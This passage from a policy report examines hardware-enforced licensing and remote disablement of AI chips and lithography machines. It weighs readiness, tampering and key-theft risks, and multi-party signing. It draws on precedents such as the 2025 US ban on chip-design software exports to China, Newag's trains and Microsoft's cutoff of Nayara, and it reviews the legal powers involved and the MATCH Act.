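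Intel appears to have discontinued the product. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Only the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon offered it, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the newer Xeon 6 lacks it. Intel seems to have made no announcement, and it isn't clear whether owners of the older processors can still buy an activation. Ansari's April 2026 review still calls the product commercially viable, which was already out of date.

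Customers complained that Intel, through On Demand, wanted them to pay twice for circuits they already owned. As far as anyone has reported, the technology worked. On Demand is fair evidence that a large chipmaker can sell processors that respond to signed licences, but it also warns that buyers may object to them.

Intel's lock on paid processor features is much weaker evidence of whether a licensed AI chip would resist a determined owner. Intel customers who didn't pay lost a few extras but kept a working processor, so they had little reason to attack the lock. The permanent activation also never needed renewing. An owner of 50,000 AI chips facing a complete halt would have a much stronger reason to attack the lock, because billions of dollars would be at stake.

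### What is ready and what is only a proposal

Ansari sorts the mechanisms into four levels of readiness. The ones that bear on stopping or licensing chips fall out as follows.

| Readiness | What it means | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Closing a cloud customer's account, export controls, on-site inspections |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, attestation with security features that chips already have |
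| Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype | Tamper-resistant usage meters, embedded off-switches, remote disablement, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to building it | Joint control of training runs by several parties, networking limits built into chips |

This assessment and Petrie's much more optimistic one-year timetable mostly concern different opponents. Ansari considers a meter based on the counters already in an H100 the cheapest option but also the weakest, because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A company that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator would probably comply with such a meter, but a government that had seized the chips probably would not. According to Axios, CNAS likewise holds that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts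 to bypass them.

Ansari repeats a CNAS estimate that hardware able to withstand such attempts would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take four more years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Their spread could take less than four years, because the stock of AI chips is growing so quickly. If the world's computing power kept tripling every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, chips made before the change would provide only a ninth of the total two years later.

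Those older chips would not be evenly distributed, however. A rival already barred from buying new American chips would own almost nothing but older ones, which licensing would not affect.

### Tampering, stolen keys and chips without the update

Ansari divides potential attackers into companies, well-funded criminal or private groups, and states. Existing protections such as signed firmware should deter most companies, which would mainly look for software flaws. A private group with good equipment might defeat the lock on some chips. A state's laboratories could probably defeat it on any individual chip, but doing so by hand for thousands would be implausibly expensive. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, so a lock that takes weeks of expert labour per chip to remove would still be effective.

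Ansari is more worried about a state that tampers with the design or the factory, because one hidden change there could spread to an entire production run. Petrie proposes catching such changes by auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. This would require trust in the auditors, and the earlier dispute over Nvidia's H20 suggests that it is hard to prove a chip contains nothing hidden.

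Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licences and defeat the system on every chip that accepted the key. The chipmaker's firmware key is equally sensitive, because its holder could sign a version of the firmware with no licence check. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends storing the regulator's keys in specialised secure hardware and using a different key for each batch of chips, so that a stolen key would work on only one batch.

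The firmware version has another gap that cryptography cannot close. Petrie's update does nothing until the owner installs it, and an owner who expects to lose a licence has a strong reason not to. Rollback protection prevents a return to old firmware only after the update has run once. If a released version has a flaw, owners can exploit it indefinitely on any chip that stays on that version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the same point about FlexHEG: older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

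### One key holder or several

Everyone who uses licensed chips would depend on whoever runs the licensing system, including the majority who would never try to break it. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), a reply to the RAND and CNAS reports, objects that buyers at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computers on its own authority. It adds that Americans would be outraged if a foreign government put such a device in products sold to them. American chips would also become more expensive and less attractive.

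The objection is a strong one. To pressure another country with a remote shut-off, a government would have to send a command and accept the blame for an obviously hostile act, whereas with licences it could just delay signing the next one. It could also attach a new condition to each renewal, and the other country would have until the current licence ran out to comply. Long licences would weaken this threat because the chips would keep running until the licence expired, but that would also delay an emergency halt.

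Defenders can reply that some buyers would otherwise get no chip at all. Petrie suggests that governments might allow sales of licensed chips to customers they now refuse, and O'Gara and colleagues think that reliable on-chip controls could at least spare more countries from export bans. This is a decent argument for a company in a country that Washington might otherwise restrict, but it gets weaker as Huawei and others offer chips that need no American permission.

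Licence expiry has an advantage over a remote shut-off in resisting thieves and saboteurs, because there is no "off" command to steal. Someone who obtained the regulator's key could use it to keep chips running but not to halt them. To halt them, an attacker would have to stop renewals from arriving, for instance by cutting communications for longer than the licences lasted or by destroying the signing keys. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the keys would stop the chips permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

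#### Requiring several signatures

Both of Petrie's papers suggest dividing the power to sign among several parties. Suppose that n parties each hold a key and that a licence needs signatures from k of them. A thief then has to steal k keys to forge a licence, and the number of parties that must refuse in order to stop the chips is:

refusals needed = n − k + 1

Raising k makes theft harder but also makes it easier for a few parties to halt everyone. The table shows this tradeoff for five parties. The last column assumes that each party is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

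| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips | Renewals that fail by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

Requiring unanimity gives every member the power to shut down all the others. A simple majority protects best against a single government acting alone, but it wouldn't reassure China if three of the five members were close American allies, because Washington could get its way by persuading two or three of them.

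Several proposals assume an arrangement of this kind. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes chips that follow rules set by a multilateral process. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues include offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on AI training, though they concede that not every part is ready to deploy. The jointly controlled off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues mention would need something similar.

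Ansari rates joint control of training runs as speculative and knows of no prototype. The signing itself is established cryptography, but nobody has settled which governments would hold keys, how they would protect them, or what should happen when one of them doesn't answer. If silence counts as a refusal, a war or cyberattack that cut off enough members could stop the chips without anyone having decided to. If it counts as consent, anyone able to jam a member's communications could prevent it from voting for a halt.

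Joint signing also depends on where the chip stores the public keys it uses to check licences. In Petrie's 2024 design, they are part of the firmware, which the chipmaker signs. Nvidia, or a US government that could compel it, could therefore issue an update with a different list of regulators, and any owner who installed it would be back under one party's control. The 2025 design fixes the keys in the silicon, so no update can change who the authorities are. But if thieves stole enough of the matching private keys, owners could never replace the public keys in the affected chips, and a government that later left the agreement would keep its share of the signing power.

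## Past cases of vendors disabling or cutting off their customers

There are no reports of a vendor shutting down a lithography machine or an AI chip to punish or restrain its owner. In other industries since 2022, a software firm has closed an oil refiner's accounts, someone has remotely locked a batch of stolen harvesters, and a train maker has been accused of programming its trains to break down. The closest case to AI chips is a 2025 American order that cut China off from the software used to design them.

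### Chip-design software in China, 2025

On 23 May 2025, the US export-control agency BIS sent Cadence and Siemens letters saying they now needed a licence to supply certain chip-design software to anyone in China. Cadence (2025) disclosed the terms in a stock-market filing. Synopsys, the third large vendor, received its letter six days later (Synopsys, 2025).

The vendors complied quickly. Schnitger Corp's *Siemens' update on US China EDA ban* (2025) reports that Siemens immediately shut off access to the affected products and stopped delivering, licensing and supporting them. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) cites a source at a Chinese chip company who said that by 29 May the company could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre, a widely used tool for checking designs. Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services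 and take no new orders, according to an internal letter described in the Taipei Times (2025). DIGITIMES reported that Synopsys also closed its support website to all users in China, including employees of foreign multinationals.

Copies of the design software already installed in China kept working. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) advised that the letters did not affect software running on a customer's own premises, but did prohibit updates, patches and other services. Design software normally checks a licence file that the customer already holds, so blocking downloads does not stop it. No vendor is reported to have tried to revoke a valid licence.

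The ban would have done more damage over time, as contracts ended. Stewart Randall, a consultant who helps Western technology firms sell in East Asia, said in TechNode (2025) that companies with contracts about to end could face design delays, while others had longer to find alternatives. If, for illustration, contracts lasted three years and their end dates were evenly spread, fewer than 4% would have run out in the 40 days between the first letters and the end of the ban, and a third would have run out within a year.

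Synopsys began to relax its suspension in June. Mo and Goh of Reuters reported that it had resumed selling some hardware and ready-made circuit designs to existing clients and had partly reopened its support site, but was still not selling its essential design tools. On 2 July BIS withdrew the letters to all three companies. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025) says that Siemens had restored full access by 3 July, and TrendForce reported that Synopsys expected to resume full support within three business days.

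Chinese chip designers regained access to the software because their government could withhold rare earths that American industry needed. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as Washington's response to Beijing's slow approval of rare-earth exports. The ban ended after the two governments agreed to ease their respective controls.

#### Lost projects and Chinese substitutes

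The ban seems to have hurt new projects more than existing ones. In September 2025 Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, blamed a weak quarter partly on deals that fell through because the restrictions had disrupted "design starts in China" (Reuters, via 106.5 The Buzz). The company's shares fell nearly 35% in a day (Reuters, 2025). Ghazi also blamed trouble with a large chip-manufacturing customer, so the ban does not explain the whole fall, and a chief executive with bad results has reason to blame government policy. But his account is plausible, because a designer halfway through a chip can finish it with the tools already on its servers, while one about to start a two-year project has to consider whether those tools will still be supported at the end.

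Chinese customers had no full substitute for the three foreign vendors' design software in 2025. China had at least 60 companies making such software, more than the rest of the world combined, but Randall judged that their proven tools were mainly for older or simpler chips. Tools that supposedly supported seven-nanometre designs covered only part of the process. Randall estimated that the three foreign vendors had about 80% of Chinese sales, down from more than 90% in 2019.

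Earlier American restrictions had already for years barred Huawei, the company that matters most for Chinese AI chips, from licensing chip design software. This slowed Huawei's chip design but did not stop it. Randall wrote that even its Ascend AI chips relied on imported design software, which would mean that Huawei was still using old copies or getting newer ones indirectly. He noted that Chinese firms used shell companies to import technology they could not buy openly.

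Work on replacements has continued since the ban ended. Empyrean, China's best-known maker of chip-design software, has been buying firms to fill gaps in its range, including tools that place and connect a chip's components, according to Li's *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (2026). In November 2026, Huawei presented a set of Chinese tools that it had linked together and used on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). One of the suppliers, which has an interest in saying so, called it the industry's first successful integration of a domestic tool chain. TechNode does not mention how advanced the chip was. In June 2026, analysts quoted by Cao expected progress to be hard for Chinese vendors. Synopsys wants to stay in the Chinese market and in October was looking for Chinese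 AI laboratories to work with, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026).

It's hard to say how much of this the 40-day ban caused, because Huawei and Empyrean were building such tools well before May 2025. But the ban gave other Chinese chip designers, who had been free to buy American software, a reason to try domestic tools. Randall thinks these tools had lacked real use by customers more than anything else.

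### Harvesters stolen from Melitopol, 2022

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the next few weeks, troops emptied a John Deere dealership there, taking 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, traces some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where their GPS equipment last placed them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

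Accounts differ on who locked the stolen machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealer, Agrotek. According to the German broadcaster DW, Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose equipment was also stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, writes that the lock disabled only some of the equipment, and that the major manufacturers did not reply to questions in time.

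Nobody has published when the lock took effect. It could have been minutes after the theft or weeks later, while the harvesters were on the road. Any delay hardly mattered for farm machinery, since the thieves had no crop to harvest in April.

CNN's unnamed contact in Melitopol said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and that the harvesters would be worth some money as spare parts even if they stayed locked. Some experts told DW that hacking the software was possible. It isn't publicly known whether the consultants succeeded. Most of the story comes from that one contact, although Väderstad's comment supports the claim that a remote lock existed and that someone used it.

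The remote lock did not deter the thieves, who either did not know about it or did not care, and the dealer still lost the harvesters. It only kept whoever had the machines from using them, at least for a while.

### The Newag trains, 2022

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, had 11 Impuls trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag. In spring 2022 the trains began to reach a million kilometres, when they were due for a major overhaul. According to London Reconnections, an independent workshop called SPS won the contract for the work, but the overhauled trains would not start.

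Other trains then failed too. According to RAILTARGET, when workers coupled a working train to a failed one to tow it away, the working train also stopped. Another Impuls stopped at a different workshop, in Szczecin. Trains that SPS had never touched stopped after standing in a shed for ten days, according to Notes from Poland (2023), which made people in the industry suspect the software. With more than half its Impuls trains out of service, the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day. Newag attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but SPS found no mention of one in 20,000 pages of documentation.

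SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, who analysed the software for about two months and got the trains running again. Service resumed in August 2022. The researchers presented their findings publicly on 5 December 2023, concluding that Newag had deliberately interfered with the software to force failures (Railway Supply). They described hidden conditions under which a train would not move, such as after it had spent time in an independent workshop or passed a million kilometres (Rollingstock World).

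Newag denies this and says that outsiders tampered with its control systems. It demanded that operators take the repaired trains out of service because they might be unsafe. 404 Media found no evidence for the safety claim, and Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' findings trustworthy. In 2024 Newag sued SPS and the researchers for €1.37 million, alleging defamation and breach of copyright, and SPS prepared a counterclaim for the time the trains had stood idle. The competition office and prosecutors in Kraków opened investigations. From March 2024 Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau also audited a contract for 17 Newag trains in another region, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

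If the researchers are right, the lock was already in each train and was triggered when its conditions were met, without a command from Newag. A hidden shutdown date in an AI chip's driver would work the same way. The trains had carried passengers for years before anyone found the lock, in an industry with strict safety approval. This lends some support to Chinese officials' doubts about Nvidia's assurances on the H20, because it shows that a customer can own a product for a long time, with thousands of pages of documentation, and not know that its maker can stop it. But the lock became much less effective once it had been triggered, because the failures gave SPS a reason to pay someone to look for it.

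### Microsoft and Nayara Energy, 2025

Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. Nayara runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of the company. Employees lost access to Outlook email and the Teams messaging and meetings software. Nayara complained that it could not access its own data or products for which it held fully paid licences, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

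The suspension took effect immediately because the accounts and data were on Microsoft's computers. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for email in the meantime (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). It also sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to the company on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing (WorldECR 2025). The interruption lasted less than two weeks.

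Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the court never decided whether Microsoft had the right to cut it off. Microsoft said it was still talking to the EU about keeping the services going (IANS, *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case*, 2025).

Nayara's statements differ on how much harm the suspension did. While suing, it called the services critical, but after they were restored it said there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Losing email seriously inconvenienced the office staff but did not stop the refinery. The refinery did cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage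 of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What the vendor used | Time to take effect | What still worked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software, China | Service withdrawal, with licence expiry to follow | Days | Installed copies | The US lifted the ban after 40 days, following a trade deal |
| Melitopol harvesters | Remote shut-off | Unknown | Spare parts | No confirmed recovery |
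| Newag trains (disputed) | Hidden lock built in beforehand | At once, when its conditions were met | Trains that had not met the conditions | Outside researchers got the trains running after two months |
| Nayara Energy | Closing accounts on the vendor's own computers | At once | The refinery | Microsoft restored access within two weeks, after a lawsuit |

Cutoffs had immediate effects where the vendor ran part of the product itself, as with Nayara's email and the Chinese customers' support website, or where the product contained a working lock. Neither was true of the software Chinese chip designers had already installed. They lost access to the newest version and to technical support, and few of them could have been seriously affected by either loss in 40 days.

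Substitutes mattered less to the outcome than one might expect. Nayara had another email provider within days but still wanted its old data. Lower Silesian Railways found replacement trains but still wanted its own back. Chinese designers had the poorest substitutes of the three but apparently suffered the least in the short run, because they did not need substitutes yet. If the ban had lasted two or three years, the harm would probably have depended on the quality of Chinese design software.

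In both cases where a vendor openly cut off a paying customer, the vendor restored service under pressure, which came from a court in Delhi in one case and from Beijing's control of rare earths in the other. Neither customer had to defeat the restriction technically. The two cases are therefore poor guides to a war or a serious crisis over AI, when Washington would be much less willing to trade the restriction away and no Chinese court could persuade an American company to defy its own government. China's rare earths would still give it some leverage.

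These shutdowns and cutoffs also hurt the vendors. Synopsys lost deals in China, and Newag faced several investigations and a public argument about whether its trains could be trusted. This damage outlasted the interruptions. Any vendor considering a shutdown would have to expect lost deals and distrust even from customers it wasn't targeting, and ASML and Nvidia have far more such customers than Newag does.

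### How far this carries over to a fab or a data centre

The Melitopol harvesters are the weakest guide to how disabling chips or lithography machines would work, although they are the case cited most often in discussions of remote disabling. A harvester is built to work alone in a field and report its position over a mobile network. The thieves were soldiers who had no warning of the lock and no engineers of their own. A large fab or data centre has a security team that decides which connections to allow, and its owner can keep specialists on hand. Each harvester was worth about $300,000, a tiny fraction of the price of an EUV machine, so an owner would have reason to spend far more time and money getting a disabled EUV machine to run.

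The trains are more informative because the people working on them had skill, time and physical access to the machines. The work took three researchers two months. That figure does not apply directly to AI chips, which have secure boot, or to lithography machines, which are far more complex. A government, however, would assign many more people and could accept ruining a few machines. Unlike an army occupying a fab, SPS also knew how to maintain the trains once they would start, and could get parts for them.

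For AI chips already in a data centre, the design-software ban is the best precedent. It applied to professional chip companies in China, the main target of American export controls, which ran specialised software on their own premises, much as data centres run Nvidia's drivers and CUDA libraries. The vendors obeyed within days, but installed copies kept working. A similar letter from BIS to Nvidia would probably stop new downloads and support while existing clusters kept training. Fujian Jinhua fared much worse when American toolmakers withdrew in 2018, but its fab was not yet in production.

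An AI developer that rents chips from a cloud company is in a similar position to Nayara, but it would lose more if the provider closed its account. Nayara lost its email but kept its refinery, while the developer would lose the machines that do its main work, and perhaps its data.

None of these vendors tried to stop thousands of machines at once, and none faced an owner who had prepared for a shutdown. The Chinese designers had seen Huawei lose access years earlier, but the May 2025 letters came without warning and covered companies that had never been on an American blacklist. Nayara, SPS and the thieves in Chechnya were also surprised. Surprise gives a vendor its best chance of success, yet the harvesters are the only products not known to have worked again.

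The list is also skewed towards disputes that reached the press. SPS and Nayara went public because they were in conflict with the vendor, and CNN learned of the harvesters from someone close to the dealership. A customer who gave in to a vendor's threat would have had no reason to tell a reporter, and neither would a vendor whose remote lock had failed.

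## Who would have to order or permit a shutdown

Governments caused two of the recent cut-offs, at Chinese chip designers and at Nayara, but neither told a vendor to disable anything. The vendors worked out for themselves what the new restrictions required them to stop doing. A government can easily forbid a company to supply something, but its power to make the company disable something already sold is much less certain, which limits the remote-disable capabilities it could lawfully use.

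### Legal power over goods already sold

Nvidia is subject to American law. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department restrict exports, re-exports and transfers of American technology, along with some kinds of help that Americans give foreign projects. The department could use it to forbid Nvidia from sending a Chinese data centre new drivers or replacement parts, but the act gives no express power to order Nvidia to disable a chip that a customer already owns.

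The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a more promising basis for such an order. After declaring a national emergency, a president can use it to "direct and compel" certain dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, including the property's use. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a Chinese company's GPUs. No president is publicly known to have used the law this way, and the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs, so judges might well read it narrowly. But if Nvidia had a working way to stop the chips and obeyed the order immediately, a court ruling would come too late to help their owner.

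Rented chips are easier to shut off, because a cloud company supplies the computing power continuously and can be ordered to stop. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Paktechstan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would do less. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have been diverted.

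The Dutch government has jurisdiction over ASML and licenses exports of the company's advanced machines under EU and national rules. It can refuse a licence or withdraw one before a machine ships, as it did for a few DUV machines bound for China in late 2023. These rules don't expressly let a minister order ASML to stop a machine in a foreign fab.

The Dutch government has emergency powers over companies. In September 2025 it used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to issue an order letting it block management decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. It suspended the order seven weeks later, after China had halted exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers had begun to run short. Parliament wrote the act to keep essential goods available, so a minister would struggle to base a shutdown on it. The assurance ASML reportedly gave Dutch officials about its machines in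 Taiwan may not have needed a statute, because a company can agree to act without one.

TSMC, which is under Taiwan's jurisdiction, owns the machines in its fabs and can stop them at any time. In a war, the government could compel it to stop them, because Taiwan's president can issue emergency decrees, which the legislature must approve within ten days. TSMC has no known way to disable chips it has sold, and governments that want to use it against a rival restrict what it makes.

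| Vendor | Home government | What the government can clearly do | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Stop exports, updates and repairs | Order Nvidia to disable chips a customer owns |
| ASML | Netherlands | Refuse or withdraw export licences | Order ASML to disable machines abroad |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Restrict chip exports, and direct TSMC's fabs in an emergency | Whether TSMC could disable any chip it has sold |

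### How American rules reach foreign companies

Washington can also restrict what ASML and TSMC supply, mainly through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign products made with American technology. The rule covers a product if either the product or the main equipment in the plant that made it is the direct result of certain American technology or software, and if the product is going to a buyer or country specified by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The maker then needs an American licence to supply the product, even if it never enters the United States.

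The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in May 2020. TSMC immediately stopped taking new orders from Huawei, and it stopped shipping to the company in mid-September, when a 120-day grace period ended. TSMC obeyed because its fabs depend on American machines, which the US government could have withheld. Huawei stockpiled chips during those four months, and the products it had already sold kept working.

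In December 2024 BIS issued a version of the rule for chipmaking machines, but exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had introduced their own controls. ASML and Tokyo Electron have therefore been able to keep supplying and servicing some Chinese fabs under their own governments' rules. The MATCH Act would end that exemption unless both countries tightened their rules to match those of the United States.

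### What the MATCH Act contains

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*) in the U.S. House on 2 April 2026, with sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill would give the government 60 days to list the equipment and fabs it covers. American diplomats would then have until 150 days after enactment to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally had not done so by then, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's toolmakers.

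Those rules would require a licence to service any equipment at a covered fab, and officials would have to refuse that licence. They would also ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, except to existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. A foreign machine usually falls under American rules for China if at least a quarter of its value comes from controlled American parts, but the bill would lower that threshold to zero. It would even count a machine that contained a chip designed with American software. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* points out that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American technology.

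The bill's introduction lists 15 Chinese companies but only states an opinion. The binding part names Huawei and Hua Hong, and covers SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT by reference to an earlier law. It also covers their affiliates and joint ventures, all Chinese makers of chip equipment, and any other Chinese-owned fab in China that makes advanced chips. Removing a company from a statute would take another act of Congress. BIS already restricts several of these companies, but it can issue exceptions, and Tom's Hardware notes that a later administration could relax its rules without asking Congress.

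The definition of servicing covers remote work as well as visits, including calibration, diagnosis, training and updates to software or firmware. Restricting servicing this broadly would withdraw support as completely as a government could, but it would not force anyone to disable a machine. It might even hinder a shutdown, because an update ASML sent to stop a Chinese machine would probably count as servicing and require a licence.

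#### How the text changed

Baumgartner soon offered a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It kept the licence requirement for servicing but dropped the instruction to refuse every application, and it gave allies 240 days. Tom's Hardware reports that the sponsors' revised draft removed a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut channels at very low temperatures, but kept the ban on immersion DUV machines. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

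The version lawmakers negotiated for the annual defence bill returns to 150 days, according to Faisal. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

| Provision | House bill as introduced | Substitute offered in committee | Defence bill, as reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
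| Longest extension | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence needed, always refused | Licence needed, refusal not automatic | American permission needed |

News reports often mix these versions up. The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China's chip equipment* describes the bill that left the committee as having a 150-day deadline and a servicing ban, but the substitute had changed both. On 7 December, Darroch's (2026) *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* still described the bill as barring ASML from servicing machines in China. DutchNews had used the same sentence in November, so it probably describes the older text. Faisal's account gives more detail about the negotiations, but it is second-hand, so the bill's terms can't be confirmed until the defence bill is published.

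### The route into the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might fail alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to do this with three export-control measures in July. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

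Support grew in November, after press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the House speaker, on the growing consensus for limiting chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to let the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act into the defence bill. Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report, confirms the endorsement but doesn't name the three bills.

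The MATCH Act was therefore very likely to enter the defence bill but was not yet law on 7 December, when Darroch reported that Congress would vote later that month. A late change was still possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip-export measure from the defence bill.

### The supporters' case

Supporters of the bill argue that American toolmakers have left parts of the Chinese market while Dutch and Japanese ones have stayed. One supporter, the Vandenberg Coalition, complains in its *STATEMENT* that allied companies can still sell and service tools containing advanced American technology where American companies may not. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Sen. Pete Ricketts' office likewise promises to close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes".

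The gap they describe is real, since ASML could keep engineers in advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 rules forced American toolmakers out. Chinese chipmakers have bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines since the start of 2024, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary by the Dutch technology site IO+ of reporting in *Het Financieele Dagblad*. IO+ also reports that FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, considers DUV lithography the easiest part of China's AI chip production to control.

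Their argument is about both security and commerce. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA took in a combined $19 billion from China in 2025, and they would prefer their foreign rivals to face the same limits. The substitute text prohibits extending the deadline in any way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The security argument could still be right, but the commercial interests help explain why the Dutch government suspects that ASML would lose business to the benefit of American companies.

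### The Dutch government's resistance

*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders, which a spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) adds that the cabinet was already preparing for that outcome.

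Sjoerdsma said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If that failed, he would ask Washington not to enforce it and would work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly with countermeasures. Ma (2026) reports these plans, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Sjoerdsma also objected that the US still let some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more from its allies.

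Ma names no specific countermeasure, but the EU has two laws it might use. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies from obeying listed foreign laws, and the EU could add the MATCH Act to the list. ASML would then risk penalties in Europe if it complied with the act and in the US if it didn't. The 2023 Anti-Coercion Instrument lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to its market. This would spare ASML that choice, but it would take months and need the support of most member states.

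The Dutch stepped up their lobbying in December. Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to a notice beside The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington. In June the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, partly because it hoped to show that no further restrictions were necessary.

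This opposition concerns a peacetime trade measure, and the Dutch complaint is about who decides. It does not imply that the Netherlands would refuse to act in a war over Taiwan, given that Dutch officials had reportedly simulated an invasion. The Dutch response to a request to halt Chinese fabs because of a dangerous AI project would be harder to predict. The government would have to accept an American judgement about the danger, perhaps based on intelligence it could not check, and bear much of the cost.

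### What the companies stand to lose

ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. IO+ reports that the usual estimate of the service revenue at risk is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but that total Chinese sales at risk could reach $9 billion. The larger figure is the better estimate of the sales at risk from a full ban, because a fab is unlikely to buy a complex machine that its maker can't maintain. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because of the bill, according to Darroch.

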